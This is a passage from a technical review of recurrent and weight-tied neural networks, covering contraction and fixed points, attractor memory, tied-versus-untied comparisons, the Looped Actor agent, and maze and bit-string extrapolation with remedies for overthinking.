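Contraction can severely limit what a network computes if the same contraction factor c applies to every input. If the update changes at most L times as fast as the input, the fixed point can change at most L/(1 − c) times as fast as the input, so it cannot match a function with steeper parts.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, showed that the limit disappears if c may depend on the input. Their example is the function 1/x for x between 0 and 1, which becomes infinitely steep near zero. The update

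y′ = y − η(xy − 1)

contains no division and has no steep parts when y is moderate. Its fixed point is the y for which xy = 1, and each tick multiplies the error by 1 − ηx. With η = 0.5, the error halves at every tick when x = 1. When x = 0.01, halving it takes about 138 ticks.

The range of outputs grows with the number of ticks, and the same formula represents steeper functions the longer it runs. Starting from y = 0, the first tick gives 0.5 for every x. After ten ticks the output can be anything up to 5, depending on x, and after 1,000 ticks anything up to 500.

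The theorem extends this to a large class of functions. An update is *regular* if it is a contraction for each input, with a c that varies continuously with the input, and if its sensitivity to the input is bounded for each state and grows at most in proportion to the state's size. Liu and colleagues prove that, on a bounded set of inputs, the functions that regular updates can express as fixed points are exactly the *locally Lipschitz* ones, whose steepness is bounded near each input but may grow without limit across the whole set, as with 1/x.

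This theorem concerns which updates exist, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable one or that a small network can compute it. There is some encouraging evidence about training from Liu and colleagues, who trained networks without enforcing regularity in three case studies, on image reconstruction, scientific computing and operations research, and found that the iterations still converged.

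Since each input has only one fixed point, a regular network that runs until it settles retains no memory of its starting state. The state it settles into is a function of the current input alone, though that function may be very complicated.

### Settling as forgetting

The first example shows how this influence disappears. After k ticks of s′ = 0.5s + x, the state is

sₖ = 0.5ᵏ s₀ + (1 − 0.5ᵏ) 2x

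This is a weighted average of the starting state and the final answer. After three ticks the weights are 12.5% and 87.5%. The fraction of the old state that remains is also the fraction of the distance to the answer that remains, so this network cannot settle faster without losing the old state faster.

Suppose an agent runs such an update for three ticks per environment step and carries its state forward. If each tick at least halves the difference between any two states, at most 12.5% of a difference remains after one environment step. After four steps, or 12 ticks, at most 0.5¹² remains, or about 0.02%.

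The states of the two copies of the agent still converge to each other when the observation changes between steps, as long as both copies see the same observations. *Differentiable reservoir computing* (2019) proves this for any recurrent update that is a contraction with the same c for all inputs. Each update multiplies the difference between the two runs by at most c. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) uses this property in networks that estimate a system's state from a stream of observations. Because the initial guess is arbitrary, the design forces the networks to forget it exponentially fast.

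Such a network can still respond to recent observations, whose effects have had less time to fade. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) proves that a feedforward network that receives only a limited number of recent inputs can closely approximate a stable recurrent one. In the halving example, a difference falls below 1% of its original size within seven ticks, during the third environment step.

With a slower contraction, the state can retain information for longer. At c = 0.99, up to 97% of a difference can remain after three ticks, and halving it can take 69 ticks, or 23 environment steps. But if the state actually moves that slowly, three ticks also take it only 3% of the way to the answer for the current board.

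A carried state can still save computation after it has forgotten the past. Suppose the input changes from 3 to 3.2 between environment steps, moving the fixed point from 6 to 6.4. A state that had settled at 6 starts with an error of 0.4, while a blank state starts with an error of 6.4, which is 16 times as large. Each tick halves the error, so the carried state acts purely as cached computation and saves four ticks.

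### Memory with more than one attractor

An update with several attractors can settle quickly and still remember. Consider

s′ = tanh(2s + i)

where i is the input. Without input, 0 is a fixed point, but the slope there is 2, so the state moves away from it. There are two other fixed points, at about 0.96 and −0.96, where the slope is only about 0.17. Positive starting states go to the first and negative ones to the second, so the state preserves the sign of its starting value for as long as the input stays at zero.

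The final states for other inputs show when that memory survives:

| Input i | Final state from −0.9 | Final state from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| **0.3** | −0.91 | 0.98 |
| **0.5** | −0.80 | 0.99 |
| **1** | 0.995 | 0.995 |

A weak input shifts the two attractors but leaves both in place. A strong input destroys one of them, so both starting states converge to the other. If the input then returns to zero, the state stays positive regardless of where it started.

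The switch happens where an attractor's slope reaches exactly 1. The slope of tanh(2s + i) at a fixed point s is 2(1 − s²), which equals 1 at s = ±0.707. Putting these values back into the fixed-point equation gives i = ±0.53. For inputs smaller than that in size there are two attractors, and for larger ones there is only one. (A weak input can still flip a state that starts close to zero. With i = 0.3, anything above about −0.31 ends up positive.)

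*On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) proves that any tanh neuron that feeds back to itself with a weight above 1 can work as a *flip-flop*, the basic one-bit memory of digital electronics. Some inputs set the bit, some reset it and some leave it unchanged. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) uses the same idea to build a recurrent unit with one parameter that controls whether it has one stable state or two.

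Settling erases everything about the starting state except which attractor it led to. Starts of 0.2 and 0.9 both end at 0.96, so the final state shows only that the start was positive. This also makes such memories hard to learn. A stored bit is safest when the state is close to its attractor, but a small change to the state there shrinks to about 17% of its size at every tick, leaving less than a billionth of it after 12 ticks. Training relies on the effects of small changes, so it gets almost no information about what the network should have stored. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* credits this argument to a 1994 analysis by Bengio, Simard and Frasconi.

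### Path independence

Anil and colleagues call a network *path independent* on an input if it approaches the same long-run behaviour from every starting state. In their simplest examples, s′ = (s + 1)/2 is path independent because it approaches 1 from any start, while s′ = s + 1 is not, because different starts always stay the same distance apart. For example, starts of 0 and 5 lead to 10 and 15 after ten ticks.

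A network that converges is path independent if it reaches the same fixed point from every starting state, so path independence here is the same as forgetting the starting state. It depends on both the network and the input. The tanh neuron is path independent when i = 1 and path dependent when i = 0.3, so a network may forget its starting state on some inputs and retain information about it on others. Contraction is sufficient for path independence but not necessary, since the tanh neuron with i = 1 can temporarily push two states further apart before they converge to the same fixed point.

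A path-independent network needs input injection, because without it the network would give the same answer to every problem. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, path independence was correlated with better results on problems harder than those in training.

An agent starts each environment step from the state it carried over from the previous one. If the network is path independent on every observation and runs long enough to settle on a fixed point, the agent follows a memoryless policy. But path independence describes the limit of many ticks. A path-independent agent that runs only three ticks per step may stop long before that limit, and its actions can then depend heavily on its past.

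The definition also allows the long-run behaviour to be a limit cycle, which can preserve some memory of the starting state. Under s′ = −tanh(2s), starts of 0.1 and −0.1 lead to the same cycle, but the two states always have opposite signs. Anyone who knows the current state and how many ticks have passed can therefore work out the sign of the start.

### An answer can settle when the state does not

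A network may use only part of its state for its answer. Let the state have two parts, with the updates

a′ = 0.5a + x

b′ = −b

and let the network read its answer from a. With x = 3 and a start of a = 0 and b = 1, the first ticks are:

| | a (the answer) | b | Step change of a | Step change of the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| **Tick 1** | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3.61 |
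| **Tick 2** | 4.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| **Tick 3** | 5.25 | −1 | 0.75 | 2.14 |
| **Tick 10** | 5.994 | 1 | 0.006 | 2.00 |

The answer converges to 6, but b keeps changing sign forever, so the whole state changes by at least 2 at each tick. A program that waited for the whole state to settle would never stop, but if it checked only the answer, it could stop after about ten ticks with an error of 0.006.

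After 12 ticks, a retains about 0.02% of any difference in its starting value, while b has returned exactly to its starting value. The conflict between settling and retaining information therefore applies to each part of a state separately, and a network can use some parts to compute an answer and others to store information.

Replacing the second update with b′ = b makes the whole state settle, and b still keeps its starting value exactly. Each value of b now gives a different fixed point. The step change is therefore zero whether a settled state has lost all information about its start or preserved part of it exactly. Under the behavioural definition of memory, b counts as a memory only if the agent's actions depend on it. Here the answer depends only on a, so neither version of b is a memory.

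## Controlled comparisons: shared weights against separate layers

A tied network can compute anything an untied one can if its state has room for every layer's results. Practical networks have much smaller states, so researchers have to measure what sharing weights loses or gains. The usual experiment trains a tied and an untied network of the same effective depth and width. The two do the same amount of arithmetic on each input, but the untied network stores more weights. Widening the tied network can make up the difference in weights, but then it does more arithmetic. No experiment can equalise depth, computation and number of weights at once, so a result always depends on which of them the researchers left unequal.

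### Images and mazes at equal depth

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared recurrent and feedforward networks of equal depth and width. Each recurrent network had a few ordinary layers at either end and a middle module that ran several times. Its feedforward counterpart replaced the repetitions with copies of the module, each with its own weights. For image classification, the effective depths ranged from 3 to 19.

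Accuracy depended on depth in almost the same way in recurrent and feedforward networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of fully connected feedforward networks did not rise steadily with depth, and the recurrent versions followed the same uneven pattern. Among residual networks with 15 layers, the recurrent version, with 12 million parameters, performed almost identically to the feedforward version, with 31 million.

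Networks that shared weights were sometimes less accurate than standard architectures. On the large ImageNet dataset, the 50-layer ResNet-50 classified 76.48% of test images correctly, while a version that shared weights wherever the layer shapes allowed reached 75.13%. A recurrent network with a third of ResNet-18's parameters scored 93.99% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.69% for ResNet-18, but it was more accurate than ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers, by 96.04% to 95.48%.

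The maze experiments tested a task that seems to need sequential work. The networks received a picture of a maze and had to mark the path between two points, and a solution counted only if every pixel was right. Schwarzschild and colleagues used mazes of three sizes, with 50,000 training examples of each, and networks of 8 to 44 layers. Deeper networks generally did better, and larger mazes were harder. At equal depth, networks with shared weights and networks with separate layers had nearly the same accuracy.

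Depth could help simply by moving information across the maze, as extra ticks do in the DRC. But eight convolutions already cover the whole of a small maze and 12 cover a large one, and accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers. The researchers also trained networks whose filters cover a wider area with the same number of weights. Depth still helped, as the results on small mazes show:

| Effective depth | Recurrent | Feedforward |
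|---|---|---|
| **8** | 75.07% | 75.59% |
| **12** | 90.41% | 90.58% |
| **16** | 94.70% | 93.84% |
| **20** | 95.19% | 95.00% |

The number of sequential steps therefore affects more than reach, and giving each step its own weights makes little difference in this task. Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the match, because the researchers chose the learning rate and training length separately for each model and dataset.

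Accuracy also rose similarly from layer to layer in the two kinds of network. In 19-layer networks for CIFAR-10, simple classifiers read the state after each of the four middle blocks. With the recurrent network they were right on 82.3%, 87.5%, 89.4% and 90.3% of test images, and with the feedforward network on 81.6%, 86.9%, 89.8% and 90.6%. A recurrent network may be able to imitate a hierarchy of specialised layers, or the feedforward network may already have been doing something repetitive.

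### Refinement without shared weights

Earlier work on residual networks supports the second explanation, at least for their later layers. A residual block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

h′ = h + F(h)

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that a series of residual blocks repeatedly improves an estimate of the same features. This fits the finding that removing almost any layer from a trained residual network does little damage, and that many reorderings of the layers raise the error only slightly. If each layer instead built a new representation out of the previous one, as the more traditional view holds, removing a layer should ruin everything after it. This happens in a plain 15-layer network, where removing any layer raises the error on CIFAR-10 to about 90%, no better than guessing.

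Greff and colleagues also measured how far the features in a 50-layer residual network were from their values at the end of each stage, using 5,000 images. In the first three of the network's four stages, the average difference was close to zero, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than the effect of removing layers, because the true target of a feature is unknown. If the last output of a stage is used as the target instead, even a random walk gets closer to its own end point.

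Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, explained why training might produce refinement. For a small correction, the loss after the block is approximately

ℓ(h + F(h)) ≈ ℓ(h) + F(h) · ∂ℓ/∂h

The block therefore lowers the loss if its correction points against the gradient, as a step of gradient descent on the hidden state would. In trained networks the corrections pointed that way on average, most clearly in the later blocks. Early blocks can instead build the representation that later blocks refine. In one such design, the first block's correction was up to twice as large as its input, and removing that block drastically reduced accuracy.

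If the later blocks all do similar work, they should be able to share weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues tried this in a 110-layer network, sharing all but the first few blocks of each stage. The simplest version trained badly, because applying the same block again and again made the activations explode. It worked much better when each repetition had its own batch normalisation, an operation that rescales the activations (and so, strictly speaking, the repetitions no longer computed quite the same function). The test errors were:

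| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **38 layers, untied** | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| **110 layers, partly tied** | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| **110 layers, untied** | 1.73 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

With the same number of parameters as the untied network, the tied network was slightly better on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. With the same depth, it was worse on both. A network can refine its features iteratively without sharing weights, and sharing them can make it perform worse.

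### The price in language models

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimated how much language models lose by sharing weights. They trained models of equal effective depth that ran a block of layers 1, 2, 4 or 8 times, and fitted a formula in which r passes through one block are worth r^φ separate blocks. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones, and at 0 it would add nothing. They found φ = 0.46, which makes four passes worth about 1.9 separate blocks. A model with 410 million parameters and four passes performed about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

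The ranking can change when the tied model is wider. In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), tied models with two passes had slightly higher prediction error than untied models of the same width, by 0.013 nats on average. Wider tied models, with about 80% as many parameters as the untied models, had the lower error in all twelve pairs of runs, but they used 15–22% more computation.

When training data is scarce, giving each layer its own weights can hurt performance. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) compared a looped model of 97 million parameters with a 48-layer untied model of about 350 million that used the same amount of computation. After training on text alone, the looped model led by 5.36 percentage points on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge. The test was fairly careful, since the researchers registered the comparison in advance and chose a learning rate separately for each depth. But most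 of the lead came from the untied models, which got worse with depth, falling from 75.21 to 73.84 to 70.80. The looped model scored 76.16, less than a point above the shallowest untied model.

### How a learning rate can decide the result

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, showed how much such comparisons can depend on training settings. Their task lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model has to follow a given number of links from a starting node. One transformer ran a block of four layers eight times. The other had 32 separate layers and eight times as many parameters. The number of training runs that solved the task depended on the peak learning rate:

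| Learning rate | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| **0.001** | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| **0.0003** | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **0.0001** | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The untied model could learn the task, but over a narrower range of learning rates than the tied model. It failed at the highest rate, so testing only that rate would wrongly suggest that it could not learn the task at all. Tying therefore has a practical advantage, since nobody can try every setting. On a longer cycle of 32 nodes, at the middle rate, one of three tied models learned to follow up to six links, while no untied model got beyond one. However, weight tying was not the only difference, because the tied models also started from different initial weights than the untied ones and received a signal that identified the current pass.

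The researchers then looked for the intermediate nodes with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's hidden state. In the tied model, successive nodes became readable a few layers apart. In the untied model that had learned at the lower rate, the probes found no part of the walk in the first 25 layers for a question with four links. All three intermediate nodes and the answer then became readable between layers 26 and 30.

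An untied model can still learn to work gradually. When Sesodia and colleagues also trained some intermediate layers to predict the answer, two of five untied models solved the task at the highest rate, and their intermediate nodes appeared in steps, though less evenly than in the tied model. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), which used one run per setting, reports a similar contrast. Looped models reached half of their final readout score after 23–65% of their depth, and untied models of equal depth did so after 81–99%. Schwarzschild and colleagues' image classifiers showed no such difference, so gradual progress depends on the task and the training as well as on weight tying.

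### Stacking and repeating in Sokoban

The DRC agents allow a similar comparison in Sokoban. DRC(9,1), DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,9) all make nine ConvLSTM updates per environment step, but they use nine, three and one separate modules respectively. On the ordinary levels, Guez and colleagues found that DRC(1,9), which repeats one module nine times, was less effective than the other two. DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but reached a similar final score. On the medium-difficulty levels, DRC(9,1) again started more slowly, but after a billion environment steps it solved 94% of the test levels, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

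The result favours separate weights given enough training, but it does not isolate the effect of weight tying. All three agents carry a state between environment steps, so even DRC(9,1) reuses its nine modules at every step. DRC(3,3) also saves fewer parameters than having three modules instead of nine would suggest, because most of the weights are in other parts of the network. The published totals of 1.75 million parameters for DRC(1,1) and 2.04 million for DRC(3,3) imply about 145,000 per module and roughly 2.9 million for DRC(9,1).

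Guez and colleagues also compared DRC(3,3) with a residual network on the ordinary levels. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% and the residual network 96%. The difference was much larger after 20 million steps, when the DRC solved 80% and the residual network 14%. The residual network had 27 convolutional layers, so shallowness cannot explain its lower score. It also had 52.6 million parameters, about 26 times as many as the DRC, and the researchers had picked it as the best of several residual designs.

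Besides weight tying, the DRC had the advantage of a carried state, which let it continue its computation over later environment steps. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* used probes to compare the plans of two agents that carried a state, one applying two layers per step and the other four. The four-layer agent's plans were more complete at first, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few steps, and both performed almost equally well. A comparison of weight sharing should therefore use agents that carry no state.

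### The Looped Actor

Rusch and colleagues made that comparison with Looped Actor, a transformer agent whose two-layer block runs up to 16 times per environment step, with input injection. The agent stops looping when its action probabilities settle, meaning that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive sets of probabilities, a measure of how much they differ, falls below 0.001. Because the policy is memoryless, any benefit of looping must come from computation on the current observation.

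The researchers used two main baselines. One ran Looped Actor's block once, with the same half a million parameters. The other stacked 16 copies of the block with separate weights, for 32 layers and about 8 million parameters, and used as much training computation as Looped Actor would at its maximum number of passes. For Sokoban, they added a DRC(3,3) that carried no state and had about a million parameters.

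On Boxoban, the set of Sokoban levels that Guez and colleagues released, Looped Actor solved about twice as many levels as the untied stack. It also clearly beat the stateless DRC, and the single-pass agent learned almost nothing. The pattern was similar on Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of the way on a crowded board, though the single-pass agent had some success there.

On 20 simulated robotic tasks, the tied and untied agents performed about equally well. Looped Actor, the tied agent, succeeded in 69.7% of attempts and the untied stack in 68.5%, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 4.7 over five runs. A single pass succeeded in 33.0%. Which of the two deeper agents did better varied by task. Looped Actor was better at one task that involved moving two cubes (93.2% against 84.8%) but worse at swapping two cubes (6.4% against 12.8%). In a button puzzle, a single pass already reached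 89.9%, which left little room for extra depth to help, and both deeper agents averaged 91.4%.

The robotic results show that a tied agent can match an untied one while using a sixteenth of the parameters. The larger advantage on Boxoban is harder to interpret. All the transformers used the same learning rate, and *Inside the Loop* found that one learning rate could make an untied network of exactly this depth fail every time. Training also stopped after 100 million environment steps. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, the residual network went from 14% at 20 million steps to 96% at a billion, so a network that does poorly in a short run may just be learning slowly. The Boxoban comparison, which used three runs per agent, is good evidence that tying helped the agent learn under these settings, but it doesn't show that separate layers would still be worse after more training or tuning.

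Rusch and colleagues also used probes to predict which box an optimal solution would push, and in which direction. Accuracy for the next push was 27% from the encoded board alone, before any pass, 50% after one pass and 75% after 16. From one pass to 16, accuracy rose from 30% to 45% for the fourth push ahead, but only from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth push ahead. Extra passes thus mainly improved the near part of the plan, though the state held some information about distant pushes from the first pass on.

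The agent used more passes on harder boards, but only when it went on to solve them. In solved episodes, the average rose from about 6 passes with one push remaining to more than 10 with 19 remaining. In failed episodes, the number of passes had no meaningful relation to the number of pushes. An observer therefore could not judge a board's difficulty from the number of passes without knowing whether the agent would solve it.

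By stopping early, the adaptive agent ran more than 60% faster than a version that always ran 16 passes, with the same success rate. Versions trained with a fixed 4 or 8 passes did substantially worse.

### Policies with more computation

Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that extra computation can be indispensable even when an agent observes everything. For suitable time limits, there is a task that a slower policy solves perfectly and on which every faster policy does arbitrarily worse. (The theorem also bounds the length of the programs that implement the policies.)

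A version of the argument in the Looped Actor paper shows how this is possible. Some states contain a description of a program. In these states, the reward rule runs the program on the state for a limited number of steps, and if the program outputs an action in time, the other action earns the reward. A policy that always finishes within the limit must therefore be wrong on the state that describes its own program. A slower policy can run the same simulation and output the opposite action. If such states are rare, a policy that runs longer only on them needs far less computation on average than one that always runs for the same time. These theorems concern running time and apply equally to tied and untied networks.

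Ghugare and colleagues built a small recurrent network that carries no state between environment steps. At each tick it computes a proposed new state and takes a weighted average of that and the old state. This resembles damping, except that the network computes a separate weight for each number in the state. More ticks usually helped, and success on the hardest tasks rose by up to ten times with ten ticks instead of one.

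They also compared the recurrent network, run for ten ticks, with a residual network that had about five times as many parameters and used about twice as much computation. On a task of moving boxes across a grid, the recurrent network succeeded in 88.0% of attempts after a tenth of the training, and the residual network in 45.7%. By the end of training, the rates were 99.6% and 98.8%. On a 4 × 5 version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch flips its neighbours, the final scores were 72.3% for the recurrent network and 0.3% for the residual network.

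Weight tying alone does not explain these gaps. When Ghugare and colleagues put a residual block inside the loop, with shared weights and the same number of ticks, extra ticks helped much less. An LSTM in the same place did slightly better than their own design. Both successful designs have gates, which the residual block lacks. When a gated recurrent network beats an ungated feedforward one, the gates may therefore explain much of the difference.

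A further experiment tested whether extra ticks help an agent choose better actions or only collect better training data. Two agents learned from the same data, but only one acted in the environment. When the acting agent used one tick and the passive agent used five, the passive agent performed far better, so the one-tick agent's poor play had produced most of the data needed to learn a good policy. When the roles were reversed, the passive one-tick agent did worse than a one-tick agent that collected its own data. This second result is less clear, because learning from another agent's behaviour is itself difficult.

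### Plans in agents without a loop

Probe accuracy can rise across layers even when an agent doesn't reuse the same block, so the rise in Looped Actor does not by itself show that repeating a block improves the agent's plans. Bush and colleagues tested a Sokoban agent with 24 residual blocks, each with its own weights. Probes for the directions in which the agent would push boxes became more accurate until about the tenth layer, and probes for its own movements until about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent plans iteratively across its layers, and found preliminary evidence that its method resembles that of DRC(3,3).

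*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) also reports that a residual network represents a plan that influences its actions. A plan that improves during a single environment step is therefore evidence of sequential computation, but it does not show that the layers share weights or that the agent uses anything from earlier steps.

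## Tests with extra iterations: from small mazes to large ones

A trained recurrent network can run for more ticks than it did in training without new weights, whereas a feedforward network's depth is fixed. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) used this difference in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, where they trained networks on small problems with few ticks and tested them on larger problems with more ticks. A network that has only memorised small problems should fail on large ones however long it runs, but one that has learned a repeatable step should solve them when given the extra ticks they need.

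### Three tasks

In the *prefix-sum* task, the input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the input up to and including that position contains an odd number of ones. For example, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. The last output bit depends on the whole string, so information must travel further in longer strings. The networks trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits.

In the maze task, the network must again find the path from a marked start to a marked goal, and its answer is correct only if every pixel is right. The networks were trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels and tested on mazes of 13×13 pixels. Walls take up pixels too, so a 9×9 maze has only a 5×5 grid of squares. All the mazes were generated to have exactly one route between any two squares.

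In the chess task, the network has to mark the squares where the best move starts and ends. Because a chessboard has a fixed size, the researchers used difficulty ratings from Lichess, a chess website that rates puzzles by how well people do on them. They trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles and tested on harder ones. They acknowledged that a puzzle people find hard may not need more computation.

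All the networks were convolutional, so the same weights apply to a string or picture of any size. The recurrent networks repeated a block of four layers, while in the feedforward networks each copy of the block had its own weights.

### What extra ticks added

Both kinds of network solved over 97% of new mazes of the training size. On larger mazes, the recurrent networks did slightly better even without extra ticks. With 44 layers, for example, they solved 29.7% of the 13×13 mazes, compared with 22.5% for the feedforward networks.

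Extra ticks helped much more. Recurrent networks trained with 20 ticks solved about half of the 13×13 mazes in 20 ticks and more than 70% in 25. On longer bit strings, extra ticks raised accuracy above 90%. The gains in chess were modest.

Greater depth did not give feedforward networks the same ability. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained some with up to 528 layers, and the best solved 53% of 40-bit strings and 27% of 44-bit strings. The distance that information travels cannot fully explain the recurrent networks' advantage either, because a 68-layer feedforward network connects the same stretch of the string as a recurrent network that runs for 16 ticks, but it did far worse.

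The number of useful ticks depended on problem size. Extra ticks did not help on problems of the training size. Networks trained on 44-bit strings with ten ticks needed only four to solve every 16-bit test string.

The researchers also looked at the answer after each tick. On bit strings, a network's confidence rose first for the early bits and then for later ones in order, much as a person would solve the problem. In one maze, the output showed two possible routes by the fourth tick and the correct path by the seventh, but a few pixels were wrong again by the ninth. Such errors lowered the scores less than they could have, because the researchers read each answer at the tick where the network's confidence was highest.

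### Overthinking and two remedies

*Overthinking* is a fall in accuracy when a network runs for more ticks than it needs. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) found that the original design's accuracy could collapse completely when it ran for too long, and they proposed two remedies.

The first is input injection, which the original design lacked. Bansal and colleagues attached the input to the state at every tick and added a convolutional layer that reduces the combination to the usual size before the block runs.

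The second remedy is *progressive training*, which teaches the network to make progress from whatever state it is in. With a maximum of 30 ticks, each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a random number n from 0 to 29 and run the network for n ticks, without using these ticks to adjust the weights.
2. Pick a random number k from 1 to 30 − n and run k more ticks from the resulting state.
3. Measure the error of the answer, and trace it back through the last k ticks only.
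4. Run the network again from the start for all 30 ticks and measure that error in the ordinary way.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − α) × the ordinary error + α × the progressive error.

If n is 12 and k is 7, the network has to reach the solution within seven ticks from the state that the first 12 left behind. Both numbers change each time, so the network can't rely on a method that works only at a particular tick, and it is also trained to repair partial or damaged solutions. When Bansal and colleagues always set n to 0 instead of choosing it at random, accuracy on 512-bit strings fell from 97.1% to 90.3%. The best α varied by task: 1 for bit strings, 0.01 for mazes and 0.5 for chess.

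They also tested each remedy alone. The networks trained on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles, and these were their best average scores at any tick on harder problems:

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedforward** | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| **Recurrent, neither remedy** | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| **Progressive training only** | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
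| **Input injection only** | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| **Both** | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Input injection accounted for most of the improvement on strings and mazes. Adding progressive training cut the ticks needed for the best score on strings from 466 to 237 and raised the average score on mazes by about 15 points. In chess, only the networks with both input injection and progressive training kept their accuracy as they ran longer. The other recurrent networks declined seriously after about 70 ticks, which is not visible in their best scores.

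These averages include only training runs that reached 99% accuracy on their own training data. Bansal and colleagues left out the rest, which were about half of the chess networks and a fifth of the maze networks with input injection.

With both remedies, the networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201 pixels in 2,000 ticks. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel. One network also solved an 801×801 maze in 20,000 ticks, which amounts to 100,004 layers.

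A network that solves mazes of one size can still fail on larger ones. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues replaced progressive training with a penalty for taking too long. These networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 mazes.

### Why the input has to stay available

Bansal and colleagues also let a network work on one 13×13 maze for 50 ticks, then replaced its state with one from a different maze while still injecting the first maze. Networks with both remedies still solved the first maze every time, as one would expect of a path-independent network. They needed about 29 ticks after the swap, compared with 22 from a normal start. Networks without input injection never recovered, because their only copy of the maze was in the state that the researchers had replaced.

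Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, gives a mathematical reason why injection matters. Without it, the update is s′ = f(s), and the problem appears only in the starting state. The fixed points are then the same for every problem, so if the network settles, the problem can only affect which one it settles on. Labovich proves that, for almost all weights, these fixed points are isolated, so they cannot form a continuous range of answers that shifts gradually with the input.

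The selection is also hard to learn because the effect of small changes in the starting state fades as the network settles. Memories stored in attractors are hard to learn for the same reason. With injection, the input acts on every tick, so its effect on the final state need not fade.

Labovich trained small looped transformers on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit ones. Every version without injection scored 0%, while the best versions with it scored nearly perfectly. On chess and Sudoku, where the input size is fixed, networks without injection had some success but did worse on hard problems than the best networks with it.

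### Later attempts at the same tasks

Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) found in *Rethinking Deep Thinking* that success with this method can depend on the size of the network and on luck in training. They trained 30 prefix-sum networks using both remedies. These networks had 32 numbers in the state for every bit of the string, compared with 400 in Bansal and colleagues' networks. Only two of the 30 solved more than 90% of 512-bit strings.

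They traced the problem to states that could grow at every tick until the numbers overflowed. To prevent this, they made the update a contraction, with a factor c just below 1. A much smaller factor would make the network settle before information from distant parts of the problem had arrived. With this constraint and a few other changes, such as a different activation function, 28 of 30 networks passed 90%. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes still often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so Bear and colleagues trained on 17×17 mazes instead. In chess, their networks seemed to stop improving at the same level as before.

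Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, retrained networks with input injection, some with progressive training and some without it. Without progressive training, the networks solved 99.9% of 13×13 mazes, but on 31×31 mazes one run solved nearly all of them and another only 47.9%. Progressive training did not help much, with an average of 75.0% on the larger mazes. In chess, it prevented a collapse in accuracy. Networks trained with it scored 83.5% at tick 50, while accuracy without it peaked at 80.8% and fell to 0.9% by the same tick. In a sample of 512 puzzles, a network without progressive training found the right move at some point in 84.8% of them, but by the end it no longer gave the right move in any of those puzzles.

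To fix the maze failures, Tran and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the solver's answers from slightly blurred correct ones, and trained the solver to make the two hard to tell apart. Accuracy on 31×31 mazes rose to 99.9%. A much simpler change, *label smoothing*, achieved most of this gain on mazes, raising accuracy to 98.2%. It trains a network to give slightly less than full confidence to its answer for every pixel.

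The strongest result on large mazes comes from *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026). Its network solved all the 201×201 test mazes in 13,000 ticks with about 10,000 parameters, compared with 784,000 in the network of Bansal and colleagues. Each position in the state reads only its immediate neighbours, and a random selection of positions updates at each tick. Training often starts from states that the network reached earlier, which resembles progressive training. The design also stops information from passing through walls, so the network does not have to learn this constraint.

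Because information moves only between neighbours, one can watch this network work. Activity first spreads along many corridors at once. Waves then travel back from the dead ends, erasing those corridors until only the path is left.

### Dead-end filling

A well-known way to solve a maze by hand is to erase dead ends, which are squares with only one open neighbour, while always keeping the start and the goal. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that removing a dead end preserves the solution and may turn its neighbour into a new dead end. Repeating this removes whole side branches from their tips inwards.

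In this small maze, lines mark open passages, A is the start and I is the goal:

```
A --- B --- C
      |     |
D     E     F
|     |
G --- H --- I
```

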